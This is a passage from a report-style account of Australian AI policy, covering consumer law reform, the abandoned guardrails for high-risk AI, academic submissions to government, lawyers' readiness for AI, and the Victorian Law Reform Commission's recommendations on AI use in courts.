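Treasury agrees with Paterson and Maker on the first finding, that general principles can cope with new technology. But Paterson and Maker argue that risk and vulnerability make recalibration necessary, whereas Treasury saw no present case for a mandatory safety standard for AI products.

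The changes in the second, third and fourth findings are modest recalibrations that address a problem with software in general. The fourth matters for products such as smart fridges, because a manufacturer can escape liability for a safety defect that didn't exist when it supplied the fridge, even if its own later update created the defect. Fixing this would help everyone who owns a connected appliance, but it has little to do with the vulnerable customers whom Paterson and Maker emphasise.

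The third finding fits Paterson's view of responsibility well, because customers can go to the business they dealt with and leave it to argue with its suppliers. The last two findings are compatible with the chapter's argument, since a country's law can compare well with its neighbours' and still give lonely or grieving customers too little protection.

The two positions differ most on psychological harm. Some respondents to the review worried about chatbots that encourage self-harm, and wanted manufacturers to be liable. The statute's definition of personal injury excludes mental impairment that falls short of a recognised psychiatric illness, and courts have never applied the safety-defect rules to psychological harm. Treasury replied that a claim might succeed in an appropriate case, and pointed to a planned "digital duty of care" for online platforms. Parliament passed that law on 25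 November 2026, and it sets minimum safety standards for online services that include AI chatbots (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*). The opposition calls it a licence for censorship and has promised to repeal it.

Consumer advocates told the review that people need continuing access to software updates to keep their products fit for purpose, and some respondents wanted a specific guarantee of that access. Treasury treated new guarantees for all software as outside its scope. It also recommended delaying some official guidance until reforms on high-risk AI were settled. The government dropped its proposed mandatory guardrails two months later, so there is now less reason to delay the guidance.

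Treasury's confidence in the ACL rested partly on laws that Parliament hadn't yet passed. In its report, Treasury repeatedly responded to concerns about manipulation, advertising and poor customer support by pointing to the coming reform of unfair trading.

### The ban on unfair trading practices

The ACCC had argued for years that manipulative online design falls outside the bans on misleading and unconscionable conduct. After several rounds of consultation, the government introduced a bill on 1 April 2026. It passed without amendment on 2 July, according to Mallesons' *New ACL obligations* (2026), and the Australian Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026) confirms that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Parliament had separately doubled the maximum penalties for breaches of competition law and parts of the ACL to $100 million per offence, as K&L Gates' *Significant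 Changes for Australian Competition and Consumer Laws* (2026) reports.

Besides the general ban, the law requires businesses to show extra transaction fees next to the base price. Subscriptions must be easy to end, and a customer who signed up online must be able to cancel online. These rules don't mention AI, but they could matter a good deal for AI companions, which companies often sell by subscription. A companion that sends users pleas to stay and requires a long conversation to cancel would be risky under both the subscription rules and the general ban.

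Business groups thought the ban was too broad, and the Australian Industry Group feared that courts might later condemn common marketing methods because they wasted someone's time. A committee of the Law Council of Australia doubted that the old law had a gap. Consumer groups wanted the draft to cover more. In a joint submission that the Parliamentary Library quotes, the Consumer Policy Research Centre and others said it lacked the most important element, a plain statement that businesses must not act unfairly. They also complained that it focused on the sale and neglected problems that come later.

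The complaint about problems that arise after a sale is only partly right about the law as passed. The law lists impeding a consumer's ability to exercise legal rights as an example of an unfair practice, so a shop that uses a chatbot to wear down people seeking refunds could break the ban long after the sale. The ban less clearly covers a manufacturer that simply stops updating a product. The Consumer Policy Research Centre's *Countdown is on until unfair is illegal* (2026) still welcomed the reforms as a major step forward.

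The general ban protects only individual consumers, so the shop in the example could not use the ban against a developer that manipulated it into buying the chatbot, or to recover losses caused by the chatbot's mistakes. The government was consulting until 10 July 2026 on extending the protection to small businesses and to financial services.

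## Advice to governments and courts on regulating AI

In early 2024 the federal government was preparing to impose binding duties, which it called mandatory guardrails, on high-risk AI. These would go further than general statutes such as the Australian Consumer Law. The government appointed Paterson and 11 others, including specialists in robotics, copyright and Indigenous cultural property, to a temporary expert group. The group first met on 2 February 2024 and its term ended on 30 June. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024), its task was to advise on testing, transparency and accountability, including options for the guardrails.

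The minister appointed members as individuals, so neither CAIDE nor ADM+S had a seat of its own. The announcement introduced Paterson as CAIDE's founding co-director, while *ADM+S researchers appointed to new Federal Government artificial intelligence expert group* (Nickels, 2024) listed the same appointment among those of ADM+S, where Paterson is an affiliate. The government published its proposal in September, after the group's term had ended, and the proposal doesn't show what any one member recommended.

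### The guardrails and why the government dropped them

The September 2024 proposals paper listed ten guardrails for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. The guardrails would have required them to set up an accountability process, manage risks, maintain the quality and security of their data, test and monitor their systems, and make sure a person could intervene. They would also have had to tell people when AI was making decisions about them and give them a way to challenge the outcome. Finally, they would have had to share information along the supply chain, keep records, and undergo a compliance assessment.

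A system could count as high-risk depending on how severe and widespread the harm from its use might be to people's rights, health, safety or legal position, or to society more broadly. A tool that rejects job applicants would probably have qualified, but a spam filter wouldn't. The proposal also covered advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, because nobody can foresee all their uses. It left open whether to add the duties to existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that would amend the others, or pass a single AI Act.

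In its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, the government abandoned the guardrails. Jose (2025) reported in *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* that it would instead build on existing law, and each regulator would remain responsible for AI harms in its own sector. A new AI Safety Institute would help the authorities monitor emerging risks. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, said the government would keep refining the plan.

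General laws can cover harmful systems that an AI statute might miss. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme, demanded repayments from welfare recipients who didn't owe the money. In the Law Institute of Victoria's podcast *AI and the Legal System* (2026), Paterson described its algorithm as a simple comparison of two databases that rested on a mistaken understanding of the law. A statute limited to machine learning might not have covered the scheme, but the ordinary rules about when a government can claim a debt did. Relying on existing law also spares businesses a second set of duties where sector rules already apply.

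The drawback is that general law mostly applies after the harm, and only if somebody notices it. If a hiring tool marks down older applicants, they may have a discrimination claim, but they are unlikely to bring it if they don't know software rejected them. Under the guardrails, the employer would have had to tell them, and somebody would have had to test the tool first. Existing law would impose the same duties only if Parliament added them.

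On the day the plan came out, three legal academics, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, criticised it in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (2025). They argued that avoiding big legal changes made sense if the main goal was to attract investment in data centres. They pointed out that more than 75% of Australians want AI regulation, and that the European Union, South Korea, Japan, Brazil and China all have rules for AI-specific risks. Weatherall had sat on the expert group with Paterson. The three wrote the article on their own behalf, not for CAIDE or ADM+S.

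The poll figure doesn't help much in choosing between the two approaches, since someone who wants AI regulated might be satisfied with stronger privacy law. The authors' stronger argument is that the government's confidence in existing law would be more credible if it had a plan for its backlog of reforms on privacy, consumer protection, copyright, automated government decisions and a digital duty of care. Parliament has since passed the ban on unfair trading practices and the online safety law. That law's chatbot standards apply in advance, much as a guardrail would have, but they don't cover an employer's hiring tool.

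Paterson's chapter with Maker described consumer law as flexible but in need of recalibration. According to CAIDE, another chapter by Paterson, on regulating generative AI in Australia, examines how to design guardrails that fit existing law, avoid complexity and match international standards without stifling useful applications. In the podcast, Paterson said it was hard to regulate lawyers' use of AI while the profession was still working out what to do with it, and that lawyers' existing duties of care and duties to courts and clients could guide them.

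The podcast does not support dropping the guardrails. Lawyers already have enforceable duties and a regulator that can discipline them, but a software firm may owe no comparable duty to the job applicants its product rejects.

### Submissions and testimony

The Centre has given much of its formal advice in written submissions. In 2020 it made three to federal inquiries, on a national AI action plan, the Privacy Act and a survey of Australia's AI capabilities. It credits two of its professional staff, Adam Lodders and Gabby Bush, with leading them. In its report for 2021 the Centre counted four submissions, but one is a Privacy Act submission that Lodders prepared, apparently the same document as in 2020, so the total for the two years is probably six.

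Most later submissions carry individual researchers' names. The Centre for AI and Digital Ethics' *AI, Regulation and Government* lists a submission on digital identity by Megan Prictor, Mark Taylor and Bush, and a six-author response to a United Nations questionnaire on AI and disability. Paterson, Cohney and three others wrote to the ACCC's inquiry into digital platforms in 2022, and the ACCC's report quoted them twice and cited them six times. In 2023 Cohney and two colleagues answered a Treasury consultation on the same subject.

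The Privacy Act submission remains the most cited. By the Centre's count, the discussion paper, which sought views, cited it 37 times, and the final review report, which made recommendations, cited it another 17 times. The Centre's list ends in 2023, so it includes no submission on the guardrails.

Cheong gave evidence in July 2024 to a House of Representatives committee examining the digital transformation of workplaces. CAIDE lists the appearance in its annual report without describing the evidence. It states that Cheong spoke as part of the university's Future of Work initiative, so the testimony came from a member of the Centre and was not the Centre's own position. The University of Melbourne responded in its own name to the draft national framework on AI ethics before the Centre existed.

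Paterson trained Treasury staff in current issues in consumer law in 2024, the same year Treasury opened its review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law. Two doctoral candidates, Susie Sheldrick and Joshua Rose, studied small businesses in rural Australia and northern Sweden. They found that state and federal programs to help such firms use AI were substantial but not enough to overcome the digital divide, and recommended training aimed at local needs.

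CAIDE also ran five policy forums between August and November 2024, on copyright, legal education, competition, fraud, and the effect of synthetic content on elections. Panels from law, economics, technology and other fields discussed a paper prepared in advance, and CAIDE then published its own paper on the subject. The meetings followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The rule helps officials and companies speak frankly, but makes it almost impossible to trace an idea from a forum to a government decision.

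### How well prepared lawyers are

The forums responded to research from the Ninian Stephen Law Program, the Centre's project on lawyers and new technology. For the program's main report, *Ninian Stephen Law Program*, Abedi, Miller and Ahmad (2024) held interviews of about an hour each with 26 in-house lawyers from hospitals, banks, police agencies, telecommunications companies and other organisations. They used the interviews to write an online survey for lawyers in companies and law firms across Australia.

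The researchers concluded that lawyers were "ill-equipped to deal with the coming wave of emerging technology". Asked about their legal concerns in advising on new technology, 78% of survey respondents chose the absence of applicable rules and 60% the lack of earlier cases. 24% had a formal method for handling such questions. 17% worked for organisations that gave comprehensive guidance, and more than half said their organisations had only informal ways of managing the design and deployment of new technology.

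The percentages are rough, because the researchers had trouble getting busy lawyers to answer. Most participants already worked with technology, so if they felt unprepared, lawyers in general were probably no better prepared. Participants' claim that their organisations undervalued lawyers and consulted them too late needs more caution, because the study didn't ask the engineers and managers, who might have had reasons for waiting.

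The 78% figure measures lawyers' perceptions, which limits its use as evidence against the government's reliance on existing law. A lawyer who looks for a rule about AI may overlook a general rule, such as one in the ACL, that already answers the question. Official guidance and training could fix that problem without a new statute. Abedi and colleagues recommended clearer legal frameworks, continuing education, and a shared vocabulary and joint projects for legal and technical teams.

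Much has changed since those interviews. The Centre now regularly surveys public announcements about generative AI in the law, and it updated the survey in July 2025. The third edition, *AI in the Law Snapshot Report* (2026), includes law firms' purchases, tools built by courts, and guidance from regulators. For example, the law firm Ashurst tested the legal AI system Harvey with more than 525 users and reported that it cut drafting time by about 80% for certain British company filings and by 45% for first drafts of legal briefings.

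Firms have an interest in announcing their successes, so the survey is better evidence of which tools they are buying than of how well those tools work. It also does not reflect ordinary practice. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Current and emerging uses of AI in courts and tribunals* summarises a 2025 census of 1,887 Victorian lawyers, 36.7% of whom used AI in their work. They used general tools such as ChatGPT and Claude more often than the specialised legal products that large firms advertise.

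Nearly 40% of the lawyers who used AI did legal research or case analysis with it, where hallucinations do the most damage. Curran and colleagues' study of hallucinated legal information should help measure the danger, but the Centre's 2024 report listed it as research in progress and gave no method, error rate or other results. In September 2024, Curran, Paterson and the computer scientist Ed Hovy showed judges of Victoria's County Court how the tools work and where they fail.

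Paterson said in the podcast that by March 2026 a public database listed 853 cases worldwide in which courts had identified false references. Nobody can calculate a rate from this number, because nobody knows how many court documents lawyers and litigants prepare with AI or how many errors go unnoticed. Paterson once attributed such cases to ignorance of the technology, but after so much publicity now suspects that many lawyers know they should check the references and don't take the time. If so, another warning will achieve less than tools that link each statement to its source, or penalties for those who don't check.

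### The inquiry into Victoria's courts

In May 2024 Victoria's Attorney-General asked the Victorian Law Reform Commission, which advises the state on changes to its laws, how courts and tribunals could use AI safely. In its consultation paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Courts and Tribunals* (2024), the Commission thanked Paterson for advice. It separately thanked a reference group from ADM+S, whose six members included Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall. The Centre later made a submission in its own name.

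The commission quotes that submission at length on online dispute resolution, in which software helps people settle disagreements. CAIDE proposed adding it to existing courts and tribunals so that consumers could understand their rights and present their claims without paying for a lawyer. For example, someone whose laptop failed after five months could learn that the consumer guarantees may apply despite a shop's 30-day refund policy, and get help writing the claim.

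British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal already works in roughly this way. Software uses questions to narrow the dispute and suggests the right forms, and an automated tool then helps the parties negotiate. If they can't agree, a human facilitator tries to help, and a tribunal member decides any case that remains. The commission found no comparable AI system in Victoria's courts. The state's legal services regulator told the commission that AI might suit simple, low-risk disputes, including some about tenancies, fences and consumer rights.

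The people who would benefit most from AI legal help are also the least able to catch its mistakes. A consumer without a lawyer may drop a good claim because the software gives a time limit that doesn't exist. Paterson, Vivi Tan and Julian Webb weighed this danger against the benefits in a 2025 article on small consumer disputes. Prepared answers to common problems would be safer than answers the AI generates itself, but less useful for an unusual claim.

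The Victorian Law Reform Commission's final report reached Parliament on 3 February 2026 with 30 recommendations. It drew on nearly 30 submissions and almost 50 consultations, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Victorian Law Reform Commission suggests banning AI use in judicial decision-making*. The commission recommended guidelines for court users, judges and staff, a process for assessing and monitoring new tools, and training. It also wanted courts to prohibit using AI to make judicial decisions.

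These recommendations rest on eight principles, which the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals* lists as fairness, accountability and independence, open justice, the ability to contest decisions, privacy, access to justice, efficiency, and human oversight. No respondent to the inquiry opposed adopting principles, and very few wanted a special AI statute for the courts, because legislation is slow to change. Guidelines are easier to defend for courts than for commerce because courts control their own procedures and can deal directly with a lawyer who cites a false case.

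Within months, the Federal Court (April 2026) and the Supreme Court of Victoria (May) issued guidance, followed by the federal family court and Victoria's County Court. Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI* (2026) reports that the commission's principles and recommendations informed the County Court's documents. The Supreme Court's practice note allows court users to use AI, but lawyers who cite unverified output may face sanctions, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*. The inquiry clearly influenced the courts, but it is less clear how much the Centre influenced the inquiry, because the passage on consumer disputes has little to do with the new rules for judges.

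### Helping judges without replacing them

The proposed ban on AI for judicial decisions would still allow what the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* calls supportive uses. The distinction exists because people have a right to an independent and impartial judge. A judge who adopts the output of a system that nobody in the courtroom can explain may rely on a bias that neither side can see or challenge.

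Richard Niall, the Chief Justice of Victoria, said AI should be "an aid to, not a replacement of, judicial decision-making". According to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria*, the court's guidelines require judges to consider each matter and exercise their own judgement, and AI is not a substitute for reading or listening to the evidence.

A pilot project at Victoria's Coroners Court, which investigates deaths, is harder to classify as support or decision-making than correcting a judge's spelling or choosing a prison sentence. The court is testing tools that organise large files, help to prepare chronologies of key events, and help the coroner find relevant evidence and identify gaps in it. They could spare staff repetitive work and exposure to distressing material. The court runs the tests on an isolated system and intends people to keep control.

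Putting documents in date order is clerical work, but choosing the "key" events is partly a judgement about what matters. Suppose a patient died in hospital, and the software omits a nurse's 2 a.m. phone call to a doctor because the note of it is short and badly worded. A coroner who reads the whole file and uses the chronology only to find things can still notice the call. If the coroner reads only the chronology, the software's selection determines what counts as evidence, even if the coroner writes every word of the findings.

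The Supreme Court's test, applied to this case, clearly means that the coroner must still read the evidence. That reading takes up part of the time the tool was meant to save, and coroners will be more tempted to skim as the chronologies improve. Links to the original documents help to catch false entries but not missing ones. Omissions are also harder to spot in a coroner's investigation than in a trial, where each side has a reason to point out what the other has left out.

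The family and the hospital may remember the call, so it would help to give them the chronology before the coroner makes findings. This fits the commission's principle that courts should notify people when AI materially influences a decision that significantly affects their rights. Under that principle, the coroner would have to decide whether the chronology is influential enough to disclose. Treating a chronology as influential whenever the coroner relies on it to choose what to read is safer.

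Paterson and Andrew Lim, a research assistant at the Centre, have written about another borderline use. Some courts have asked generative AI for the ordinary meaning of a word, which judges traditionally look up in a dictionary. Both sides can check the same dictionary entry and argue about it, but a chatbot's answer can vary with the wording of the question and from one attempt to the next. A judge who used one would at least have to show the parties the question and answer and let them respond before relying on it.
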